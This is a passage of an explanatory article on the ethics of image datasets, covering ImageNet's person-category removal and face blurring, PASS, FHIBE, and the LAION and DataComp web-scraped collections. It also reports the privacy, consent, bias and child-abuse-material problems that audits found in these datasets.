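| Ancient | 2.5 | 89% | Many pictures show ancient artefacts |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | Any group of people talking fits |

WordNet has separate entries for a man who has recently married and a man at his own wedding, and the network confused their pictures. The team was worried about cases like "ancient", where the network learned to recognise distinctive objects but the label named a kind of person. On average, however, the network was less accurate on hard-to-picture categories, so the results don't suggest that stereotypes generally made them easy to classify.

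The test probably left out many of the worst categories, because the team used only categories with at least 1,000 approved images. Words that are hard to picture tend to have fewer.

### Recording who appears in the pictures

The team next studied the people in the remaining photographs. Of the 158 categories, 139 had at least 100 images, and the team drew 100 at random from each of those, for a total of 13,900. US anti-discrimination laws protect eleven attributes, including religion, disability and military history. Of these, the team considered only skin colour, gender and age to be visible.

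Mechanical Turk workers picked out everyone in the image who looked like a member of the category, then recorded each person's apparent gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age (under 18, 18–40, 40–65 or over 65). A label counted if at least two workers chose it and they made up at least half of those who saw the image.

The team again used control questions, this time scoring workers by how much their answers overlapped with the right ones. The score is the number of labels the two answers share, divided by the number of different labels that appear in either. For a picture of a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl, the right answer is {dark, light, female, adult, child}. A worker who takes the girl for an adult gives four of the five labels and scores 4/5 = 0.8. The team excluded anyone who averaged less than 0.5.

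The share of images labelled "dark" averaged 6.2% across the categories. It was much higher in "rapper" (66.4%), "first lady" (51.9%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). Most of the "first lady" pictures show Michelle Obama, who was in the White House while the team was building ImageNet. Without these three categories, the average would be about 5.2%. Women were also underrepresented overall, and Sharlach adds that people over 40 were underrepresented in most categories.

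### The labels and the rebalancing tool

Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the labels for gender, skin colour and age. A wrong label could distress the person in the photograph, and even careful workers can judge only how someone looks, not how that person identifies. The team acknowledged that keeping the labels private would prevent other researchers from using them to check whether their models make more mistakes on some groups than on others.

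The team instead designed a web tool that would use the labels without showing them. A user would choose a category, an attribute and a target mix, and the tool would remove images from the overrepresented groups. It would not add images, because the team expected further web searches to return the same skewed results. Sharlach gives the example of "programmer", which might contain 90% men and 10% women. A user could ask for 80% men and 20% women, which is close to the shares among US programmers, or for an even split. Yang said the team did not want to decide which mix was correct.

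A user who compared the full category with the balanced one could work out how the team had labelled the missing pictures. To make this harder, the tool would also discard 10% of the images from the smallest group. It would require at least two groups per request and at least ten images in each.

Suppose "programmer" has 1,000 images, 900 of men and 100 of women. For an even split, the tool would keep 90 images of each and remove 820, of which 810 are labelled male. Guessing "male" for every removed image would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the full category. The safeguard adds some doubt about each removed image, but very little when a category is this unbalanced. Balancing also removes 82% of the images here, and the team limited the tool to one attribute at a time partly because balancing two would leave too few.

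The team estimated that the tool could balance 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age. In February 2020, Sharlach reported that ImageNet would "soon" return with both the filtering and the tool. ImageNet seems never to have released the tool, and its March 2021 announcement of the filtered dataset does not mention it. In mid-2026, the project page by Yang and colleagues offered only the abstract and links to the paper and post. ImageNet's download page did not list the tool, and neither page gave a reason for its absence.

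### The 2021 removal and its conflicting counts

The filtered version of full ImageNet came out on March 11, 2021, without the unsafe categories or the hard-to-picture ones. The plan in the paper was to delete only the unsafe categories and mark the hard-to-picture ones as unsuitable for training.

By the paper's count, the team removed 2,674 of the original 2,832 person categories, 1,593 as unsafe and 1,081 as hard to picture, which leaves 158. ImageNet's announcement gives the number removed as 2,702, which would leave 130. The size of the full dataset matches the paper's count. Luccioni and Crawford report that it shrank from 21,841 categories to 19,167, a difference of 2,674, and a copy of the release on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, also has 19,167.

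The image counts also support the lower figure. Luccioni and Crawford list 14,197,087 images before the change and 13,153,500 after it. The difference of 1,043,587 is the sum of the paper's 600,040 and 443,547. The released data therefore match the paper, and the announcement's figure is 28 too high. None of these sources explains the discrepancy, but the simplest explanation is a mistake in the announcement. The header of ImageNet's website still showed the old total of 21,841 categories in June 2026.

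### What remained in the 158 categories

Sasha Luccioni, who had earlier arranged for experts to check ImageNet's wildlife labels, examined the new version with Kate Crawford. In their 2024 paper, they welcome the removals but find that many remaining categories make poor labels. Some overlap, such as "professor" and "assistant professor", or "tennis player" and "tennis pro". "Captain" and "runner" each appear twice with slightly different definitions. Whether someone is a "friend" or a "stranger" depends on who is looking at the picture. "President" and "ex-president" depend on the date, and the presidents pictured, all American, have since left office.

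Deleting a category did not always delete its photographs, because some were also in other categories. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from removed categories still in the dataset under other labels, equal to about 2.5% of the number of images removed. Some of the label changes are harmless, such as "songstress" becoming "singer", but pictures from "cover girl" are now under "G-string", and some from "lover" are under "bosom".

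The photographs are a more serious problem. The "model" category consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Birth" includes close-ups of women giving birth, and "sleeper" includes people photographed without their knowledge while asleep on trains and in parks. Some of the pictures show identifiable children.

Luccioni and Crawford take this as evidence against the team's idea of safety, which they say the paper never defines. That claim is too harsh, because the paper's appendix contains the students' instructions, and Luccioni and Crawford quote from it. They also wrongly describe the students, who judged only words and definitions, as judging images. "Birth" and "sleeper" are inoffensive words, and the filter had no step to look for graphic pictures, so both could pass whatever their photographs showed. In October 2019, Yang and colleagues added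 a note to their post saying they were also dealing with "potentially questionable photos", but the 2021 announcement does not report removing any.

The two teams largely agree on stereotypes. Luccioni and Crawford write that the "rapper" category contains only Black men, and Yang's workers had labelled 66.4% of the images they saw in that category as dark-skinned. Both findings could be right if the workers classed some Black men's skin as medium, though "only" may be an overstatement.

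### Automated essentialism

Luccioni and Crawford mainly object to labelling people from photographs at all, even with a well-chosen list of categories and no graphic pictures. They call the practice "automated essentialism" because it assumes that a person's identity is fixed and visible. They ask why someone hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother".

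The idea comes from Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, whose paper *Auto-essentialization* (2021) examines programs that infer gender from faces. They connect these programs with colonial efforts to impose two fixed sexes on societies that recognised more. One of their examples is SexNet, a neural network from 1991 that misclassified 8.1% of faces, compared with 11.6% for human judges. They take such errors as a sign that faces do not divide neatly into two kinds, though an early program and difficult pictures could also produce them. The objection to these programs doesn't depend on their accuracy, because a program that always agreed with its human labellers would still be repeating the labellers' guesses about strangers.

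The criticism is strongest for relationships. Better photographs or models would not show that a man is a friend or a woman is a daughter, and filtering by imageability score failed to remove these categories. The criticism is weaker for "skier", if the label means only that the picture shows someone skiing. Yang and colleagues had made a similar point when they asked whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", and whether "bridegroom" was too full of cultural assumptions to keep. They wrote that "at most" 158 categories should remain, and that every step had uncovered deeper problems they had not addressed.

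Despite these doubts, Yang and colleagues kept the 158 categories and urged caution, while Luccioni and Crawford hope that future datasets will not assign categories to people at all. A complete ban would have prevented Yang's team from finding out how few dark-skinned people were in the pictures, because they could do so only by having workers judge skin colour. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose makers paid the participants and let them state their own age and gender. This avoids guessing, but it works only when the makers can ask the people pictured, and ImageNet's team had collected its photographs from the web without contacting anyone in them.

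## Faces, privacy and consent

Removing person categories from full ImageNet did not help the people pictured in ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet team acknowledged in its 2021 announcement that many of them appear by chance in the 997 categories that are not about people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, about 17% of all images in the dataset. The three person categories together contain at most 4,350 images, so at least 98% of the images with faces belong to the other 997.

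The share of images with a face ranges from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a fish. It is 59% for clothing, 48% for musical instruments and under 2% for birds. In 106 categories, more than half of the images show a face.

Nobody had asked these people for permission. In *Large image datasets*, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane contrast this with medicine and psychology, which have developed rules of informed consent since the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki Declaration of 1964. Under these rules, people learn what a study involves before they agree to take part.

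### Nudity and identification

Prabhu and Birhane did a count in 2020, before the ImageNet team did. One program found 101,070 people in 83,436 images, about 6% of the training and validation sets. Another, covering only the training images, counted 132,201 people. The ImageNet team's figure is more than four times the higher of these counts. It is probably more accurate, because the team chose software that was good at finding small faces and had workers add the faces it missed.

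Prabhu and Birhane also used a program that scores how likely a picture is to be sexual. Five categories stood out: "bikini", two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, "miniskirt" and "brassiere". The researchers and their volunteers checked images by hand and found 62 that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, were taken up someone's skirt or showed people photographed on a beach without their consent. This is a minimum, because they concentrated on images the software had flagged. The ImageNet team later had workers mark sexual and other unsuitable content, and the workers marked 25 of the 1,350 training and validation images in "bikini".

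Anyone with such a picture may be able to find out who is in it. Prabhu and Birhane used reverse image search, which looks for online matches to a photograph, and say that they easily identified people in the swimwear and underwear categories. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. The researchers warn of blackmail, and of the danger to sex workers in countries where their work is illegal. They did not publish how many people they identified or which images they used, for fear of drawing attention to them, so readers cannot tell from the paper how often identification succeeds.

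### Why an open licence is not consent

Some later datasets, such as Google's Open Images, use only photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work under stated conditions. Prabhu and Birhane call it a fallacy to treat such a licence as consent. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants the licence, and it covers only what others may do with the work. A father who posts a picture of a birthday party can license the picture, but he can't consent on behalf of the other guests to its use in training a face-recognition system.

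Their example is *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*, a 2007 dispute over an advertisement that used a schoolgirl's photograph. They also quote the Creative Commons organisation's own statement that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". They found that Open Images contained pictures of children taken from Flickr without consent, and confirmed this with the person who had uploaded them.

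Prabhu and Birhane suggest several remedies, including deleting the worst images, blurring faces, training on artificial images and replacing photographs with ones whose subjects consented and were paid. They have doubts about the last remedy because only rich institutions might be able to afford such datasets, and the people who sold their pictures might mostly be poor.

### How the ImageNet team blurred the faces

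The ImageNet team released a face-blurred version of ImageNet-1k in March 2021. They first ran Amazon's face-detection service, Rekognition, on every image, which took less than a day and cost under $1,500. Rekognition mistook some animals' faces for human ones and missed some human faces. Only the missed faces harm anyone's privacy. Automatic detectors can also work better for some groups than for others, and would then protect those groups better.

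Mechanical Turk workers therefore checked the results, 50 images at a time. They moved, added or deleted boxes so that a box covered each face from forehead to mouth. The team had deliberately put wrong boxes in three of the 50 images. A worker who failed to correct one of these images lost a "life", and after losing two had to start the batch again.

Two graduate students then inspected 50 images from each of 20 categories that they expected to be difficult. The software had missed 43 faces and wrongly marked 110 areas, and the workers' check reduced these numbers to 19 and 25. Error rates should be much lower in the rest of the dataset, but some faces must still be visible.

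The blurring works as follows:

1. Extend each side of a face's box outwards by a tenth of the box's diagonal. A box of 30 by 40 pixels has a diagonal of 50, so it grows by 5 pixels on every side, to 40 by 50.
2. Make a mask M, which is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere.
3. Apply a Gaussian blur to both the image I and the mask. This replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The blur radius is a tenth of the diagonal of the largest face box in the picture.
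4. Combine the original image and its blurred copy: I_new = M_blurred · I_blurred + (1 − M_blurred) · I.

Well inside a large box, the blurred mask is close to 1, so the result comes almost entirely from the blurred copy. Far from any face, the mask is 0 and the picture is unchanged. At the edge of a box, the mask has values in between, which avoids a sharp border that a model might learn to recognise.

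Prabhu and Birhane were unhappy that the paper's first version did not cite their work. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* reports that the two had tried several times to contact the ImageNet team, and that Prabhu had presented their ideas at a Stanford event in which Li took part. In AI Business's *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset; object recognition algorithms maintain accuracy*, Birhane called the omission part of "a pattern of erasure of Black women's work". Russakovsky promised to add a citation, and the published paper credits Prabhu and Birhane with suggesting face blurring as a possible solution.

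### What blurring costs in accuracy

Yang and colleagues trained and tested 15 neural networks on the original images, on versions with faces blurred and on versions with a grey rectangle over each face. Average top-1 accuracy was 70.0% on the originals, 69.4% with blurring and 69.1% with rectangles. Average top-5 accuracy was 89.1%, 88.6% and 88.4%, respectively. When models trained on blurred images were tested on unblurred ones, their top-5 accuracy was on average 0.7 points lower than that of models trained on the originals.

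The averages conceal larger losses for things that people wear or hold near their faces:

| Category | Share of the object's box covered by faces | Fall in top-5 accuracy with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 points |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 points |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 points |

Some other changes have little to do with faces. Top-1 accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.0% for "Eskimo dog" and rose from 46.3% to 63.2% for "Siberian husky", though few pictures of either show a person. The two breeds look so alike that a model's prediction between them is almost arbitrary, and models trained on blurred images happened to predict "husky" more often. Top-5 accuracy hardly changed.

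Blurring also made almost no difference when the team adapted the trained networks to recognise objects and scenes or locate objects in other datasets. The team also tried a task that depends on faces, detecting features such as smiles and glasses in portraits. Eight networks averaged 53.1 after training on the original images and 53.6 after training on blurred ones, but individual results varied widely, with AlexNet losing nearly five points and ResNet-50 gaining eight. ResNet-50 had done worse after training on the original ImageNet images than with no earlier training, so this comparison is too noisy to rule out a small loss from blurring.

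### What blurring leaves visible

The ImageNet team worried most that people would take blurring faces for a guarantee of privacy. A friend or a program may still recognise someone from their height or clothes. The pictures can also contain names, addresses or number plates, which the team did not try to hide.

Reverse image search is a more direct threat, because the unblurred part of a picture may be enough to find the original online, with the face visible. *PASS* (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021) credits this objection to Prabhu and adds that a blurred photograph is still personal data under European data protection law if the context makes the person recognisable.

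Software may also undo some of the blurring. Tech Policy Press' *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now* argues that blur is predictable damage, which image-generating models are especially good at reversing or approximating. A realistic reconstruction may show the wrong face, so this threat is less certain than that of someone finding the original image. Covering each face with a solid rectangle would have removed everything inside the box and, by the ImageNet team's figures, lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points more than blurring did.

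### PASS: leaving people out

Asano's team at the University of Oxford built PASS for pretraining, the stage before a model is adapted to a particular task. Many researchers now pretrain models with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. In one common method, a model receives two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other pictures.

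The researchers started from a public collection of about 100 million Flickr images and narrowed it down:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Keep only the Creative Commons licence that requires just attribution | 17 million |
| Remove damaged and single-colour files | 10 million |
| Remove images in which software detects a face or a person | 6 million |
| Limit each photographer to 80 images, take a sample, check it by hand and remove duplicates | 1.44 million |

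A company's annotators spent three weeks checking the images by hand for people, body parts, number plates, signatures and offensive content. They earned 150% of the minimum wage and flagged about 2% of the images, mostly for number plates. The researchers reviewed 2,000 of these decisions and found two minor cases the annotators had missed. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 1.44 million images would still contain something they shouldn't, but two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number could be a few hundred or several thousand.

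To measure the effect of removing people, Asano's team also made a version of ImageNet-1k without them. The table shows results for the same network, pretrained on each dataset with the same self-supervised method. The first four rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give average precision, a standard score for detection tasks.

| Test | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k without people | PASS |
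|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k's categories | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Types of place | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Pressed plants | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Finding people in pictures | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Mapping the surface of the body | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

Removing people from ImageNet lowered scores by at most two points. PASS does worse on the first and fourth tests, probably because ImageNet's pictures show the same kinds of object as those tests. The last two results are possible because the networks learned about people afterwards, from labelled photographs in COCO, another collection of web images. A model trained this way therefore still depends on pictures of people who were never asked for consent, though it uses fewer of them.

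PASS has no labels, so it can't replace ImageNet as a benchmark. Asano and colleagues also acknowledge that its pictures come mainly from the United States, Europe and Japan. Its licence requires the dataset to credit photographers by their Flickr usernames. Studying the links between usernames and images could reveal who the photographers are, so the researchers ask users not to do this.

### FHIBE: asking and paying people

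Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is meant to check whether systems that must be tested on images of people work equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. The paper compares FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets, only four of which mentioned consent. One of these was Dollar Street, whose households had agreed to be photographed, though not for the development of AI.

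FHIBE's participants sent in pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They passed a short English test to show they could understand the consent form, which explained how the data would be used, and then signed it. Median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony AI promises to replace a withdrawn image, where possible, with one of a similar person. The team used an image-generating model to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked the results by hand. The team chose this over blurring faces because tattoos and birthmarks can also identify people.

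The detailed records help explain a model's errors. The face detector RetinaFace, for example, was less accurate for men than for women, partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Asano's team had used a version of RetinaFace to remove people from PASS, which shows why the later check by hand was necessary.

Even when researchers ask for consent, some submissions may be invalid or fraudulent. Xiang and colleagues collected 28,703 images and rejected 5,855 for faulty consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person shown. They then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining participants, found pictures of 14 online and excluded those people too. If the same rate (3.5%) applies to the roughly 1,600 people they did not sample, about 57 more would have pictures online, though some may have posted the photographs themselves. The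 researchers suspect that good pay attracted fraud, especially because older people and other groups that were hard to recruit earned more.

FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than those in web collections. People tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why many models score higher on FHIBE than on web images. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a system works on ordinary photographs.

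| | Face-blurred ImageNet-1k | PASS | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.43 million | 1.44 million | 10,318 |
| People | Shown with blurred faces | Removed | 1,981 |
| Permission | None sought | Photographer's licence | Signed consent from the people shown |
| Main use | Training and testing object recognition | Pretraining without labels | Testing for bias |
| Reported cost | Under $1,500 for face detection, plus crowd work | Not given | About $758,500, plus staff time |

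FHIBE cost about $308,500 for images and $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform, or about $74 per released image. Payments for images alone were about $30 per released image, because nearly two-thirds of the images collected were left out of the dataset. At $30 per image, a training set the size of ImageNet-1k would cost about $38 million, compared with $1.4 million at the price GeoDE paid for pictures of objects. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) gives evaluation as the dataset's purpose, and Xiang's team says that collecting data this way at the scale needed for training requires further research.

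Prabhu and Birhane's other doubt, about who would sell their pictures, is also unresolved. About 72% of FHIBE's images come from lower-middle-income countries and 45% from Africa. This corrects for the shortage of such pictures in web collections, and the pay was high by local standards. But high pay can make it harder for someone who needs the money to refuse, and the right to withdraw helps only if participants remember, years later, that their pictures are in the dataset.

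## Image–text datasets filtered by machine

FHIBE cost about $74 per released image. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report in *Multimodal datasets* that LAION, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 would add at least a billion images to its dataset. LAION could do this so cheaply because it collected links to images along with the text that web pages already attached to them, and used a program to decide which to keep. It did not draw up a list of categories or have crowd workers check the images.

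This method suits models such as CLIP, which learn from captions instead of category labels. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion also learn from pairs of images and text.

### How a pair gets in

Many web pages give an image alternative text (alt text), a description that software can read aloud to people who can't see the picture. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly saves copies of billions of web pages and publishes them. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how LAION turned these copies into a dataset:

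1. Find every image that has alt text, and use a program to sort the texts into English, other languages and no clear language.
2. Download the image. Drop the pair if the text has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes.
3. Use CLIP to score how well the image and the text match. Keep English pairs that score at least 0.28 and other pairs that score at least 0.26.
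4. Publish the image's web address, the text and the score, but not the image itself.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained them to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption, and different lists for an image and another image's caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, u and v:

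s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an image at (3, 4) and a caption at (12, −5). The score would be (3 × 12 − 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 16/65, or about 0.25, so LAION would drop the pair if the caption were in English. A caption at (24, −7) would score 44/125, or about 0.35, and LAION would keep the pair.

Birhane's team used CLIP to score two captions of their own against a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, and a caption describing her as "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. The cut-off for LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 414 million pairs, was 0.3, so its filter would have kept the wrong caption and dropped the accurate one. The researchers attribute this to gender bias in CLIP. That may be part of the reason, but the second caption also mentions her smile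 and orange suit, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the word "housewife".

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a contest in filtering data. Contestants all train the same model and compete to choose the best data for it, whereas entrants in the ImageNet challenge competed to build the best model from the same data. They can select from CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion image–text pairs, about 900 times the number of images in full ImageNet. To make it, Gadre's team found about 88 billion candidate pairs in Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe material and near-copies of test images, then took a random selection of the rest. Their own best entry, DataComp-1B, keeps 1.4 billion pairs.

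### Where the judgement went

ImageNet's makers had to decide what counted as a "husky" and how many workers had to agree. The makers of image–text datasets still make choices of this kind, but they make them when they set up the filter:

| Choice | LAION-5B | DataComp-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before the CLIP filter | About 50 billion | 12.8 billion |
| CLIP cut-off | 0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest | The top-scoring 30% |
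| Languages | 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, 1.27 billion unclear | English only |
| Sexual or otherwise unsafe content | Mostly tagged and left in | Removed if detected |
| Pairs kept | 5.85 billion | 1.4 billion |

CLIP's scores for how well an image matches its text depend on the 400 million pairs on which OpenAI trained it. OpenAI has not released these pairs, so nobody outside the company can check what kinds of captions shaped the scores. OpenAI also advised against using CLIP in any deployed system. LAION gave similar advice about its own dataset, but companies used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which have millions of users.

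The cut-off depends on what the makers want the data for. Gadre and colleagues found that keeping about 30% of CommonPool produced the models that did best on 38 tests. Larger subsets included too many images with poorly matched text, and smaller ones had too little variety.

LAION tagged about 3% of its images as sexual and let users decide whether to exclude them, because it wanted researchers to be able to study such material. Gadre's team instead removed about 19% of its downloads for unsafe images or text. These percentages don't show which team's detector was stricter, because LAION's figure excludes text and covers only images that had passed the CLIP filter.

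ImageNet's categories also influenced which images went into DataComp-1B, although that dataset has no categories of its own. The team used CLIP to sort CommonPool's images into 100,000 groups of similar pictures, then kept only the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. A CLIP model trained on all of CommonPool scored 72.3% on ImageNet. The CLIP cut-off raised this to 76.4%, and adding the ImageNet step raised it to 79.2%. The ImageNet step added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on average across all 38 tests, presumably because choosing pictures that resemble a test's pictures helps most on that test.

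### What the filter leaves out

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied the 30% cut-off to a random 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language. Pairs from websites with non-Western country addresses tended to pass less often, as did pairs whose captions contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender".

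The researchers used Amazon's Rekognition to estimate the gender of the person in each of 11,000 single-face images. Images of apparent men outnumbered those of apparent women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. Together with the reported 3.8-point difference in pass rates, these figures imply that about 29% of the men's images passed and about 25% of the women's. The researchers call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter removes a larger share of what was already scarce.

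The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers grouped the same images by apparent race, the White group was by far the largest, at 66.8%, but had a lower pass rate than the Black and Latino groups. Programs guessed the gender and race, with the same risk of error as in earlier counts of ImageNet's faces. The study also can't establish that CLIP treats the groups differently when everything else is equal, since pictures of one group might, for example, come more often from websites with careful captions.

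Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any kind of website, 20 percentage points above the next category, so the filter favours images whose owners charge for them. These sites probably do well because they need accurate descriptions to sell their pictures.

### Sexual and hateful content in LAION

A CLIP score measures whether the text fits the picture, so an accurately described pornographic image can easily pass the filter. In September 2021, Birhane's team typed ordinary words into LAION-400M's public search page. Searches for "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" returned pornography, and the results included images of rape.

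The search tool might have favoured such images, so the researchers also searched the dataset's text directly. They found every caption containing certain words, then counted how many of those entries had a sexual term in the caption or web address:

| Word in caption | Entries | With a sexual term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% |

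These percentages may be much too high, because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel". LAION's detector had rated 79% of the suspicious "desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues take this as a failure of the detector, but some of these entries may have been harmless. They also saw pornography directly in the search results, and that finding doesn't depend on this count.

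The team also doubted that anyone could clean such a collection by hand. ImageNet had fewer than 15 million images, and its makers still took about ten years to remove the worst categories. The auditors reported nausea and headaches from looking through the results.

In a later audit, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether a larger dataset contains a higher share of hateful text. They took 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A language program gave each caption a probability of being hateful, of targeting a person or group, and of being aggressive. With pᵢ as the highest of the three for caption i, the "hate content rate" is the percentage of the N captions for which pᵢ is above 0.5:

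HCR = (100/N) Σ 1(pᵢ > 0.5)

The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in relative terms in the larger dataset, though fewer than one caption in a hundred counted as hateful in either. LAION had also lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, which the researchers mention as a possible explanation, so the increase may not be due to size. They also found that removing images tagged as unsafe left some hateful captions in place, because LAION's detector analysed only the images.

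### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. David Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet. A summary on the group's website, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, describes hundreds of known images. LAION (2024) puts the number of links to confirmed or likely abuse material at 1,008.

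LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. In its first statement, LAION had stressed that it published only links and had filtered out illegal content before release, but the filters evidently missed some. Publishing only links gives limited protection, because anyone who uses the dataset has to download the images.

To clean the dataset, LAION worked with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which keep lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, so LAION could compare codes without opening any pictures. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 Stanford had found. Many of the others probably no longer worked. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that holds only for images the organisations already knew about, because the lists can't be used to count unknown ones.

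On 30 August 2024, LAION released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. One version is for general research, and the other also leaves out most sexual material. From both versions, LAION removed about 65 million pairs that its "unsafe" detector had scored very high and whose text contained suspicious words. The illegal links are among these, so comparing Re-LAION-5B with the original dataset doesn't reveal which links were illegal. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information.

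LAION complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists a day before publication, and could have acted sooner if Stanford had told it directly. Thiel, in turn, thought that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). His report also recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B. PetaPixel reports that Runway later removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. LAION could not recall the copies of its dataset that others had already downloaded.

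### Documents and faces in CommonPool

Gadre's team had taken more precautions with CommonPool, including blurring faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these precautions worked. In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million pairs. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal information, then checked flagged images by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of which belonged to children.

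Their search for résumés shows how they arrived at an estimate for all of CommonPool:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Contains a word such as "résumé" and can still be downloaded | 3,634 |
| Shows a legible résumé or cover letter that isn't obviously fake | 805 |
| Matches a real person's online profile on at least three details | 168 |

The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so 168 images imply about 168,000 in total. Allowing for chance, the researchers estimate between 136,000 and 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the chosen words and the researchers left out people they could not find online. Some résumés gave a person's disability, religion or criminal record, or the birth dates of their children.

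Researchers ran Rekognition on 100,000 CommonPool images to look for unblurred faces. It found a face in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. Scaled up to all 12.8 billion images, that is about 109 million with an unblurred face, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces are very small and might be hard to recognise. However, 48 of the 854 images clearly showed a child under 13, which suggests roughly 6 million such images in CommonPool.

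Gadre's team knew that their free detector missed more faces than Rekognition, but at the price the ImageNet team paid, running Rekognition on all of CommonPool would have cost up to $13 million, not counting human checks. Users can also turn the blurring off. The dataset lists the position of every detected face so that it can be blurred, and someone could use the same list to collect faces.

Some files contain hidden data from the camera. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag, and 28.6% of those the researchers examined contained exact coordinates. At that rate, about 29 million images across CommonPool would contain exact coordinates.

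More than a fifth of the dataset's links no longer worked by April 2025. In 19% of these failures, the website blocked access, in some cases because it detected the download program. The captions, including any names in them, remain in the dataset even when the image is gone.

Whether this breaks the law depends on the jurisdiction. European data protection law covers personal information even if it is public, while California's law exempts much of what people have published themselves. Gadre's team intended CommonPool for research, but its licence allows commercial use, and some users who reported technical problems said they were downloading it for a company.

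### Copyright cases

Courts have begun to decide whether dataset makers may copy pictures without permission. In Germany, a stock photographer has sued LAION. The Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reports. It will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

A case about text may also affect image datasets. A Hungarian publisher has sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the European Union's highest court, argues in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that an exception for text and data mining usually allows companies to train on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that the exception requires lawful access, which rules out sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the court, though judges often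 follow such advice.

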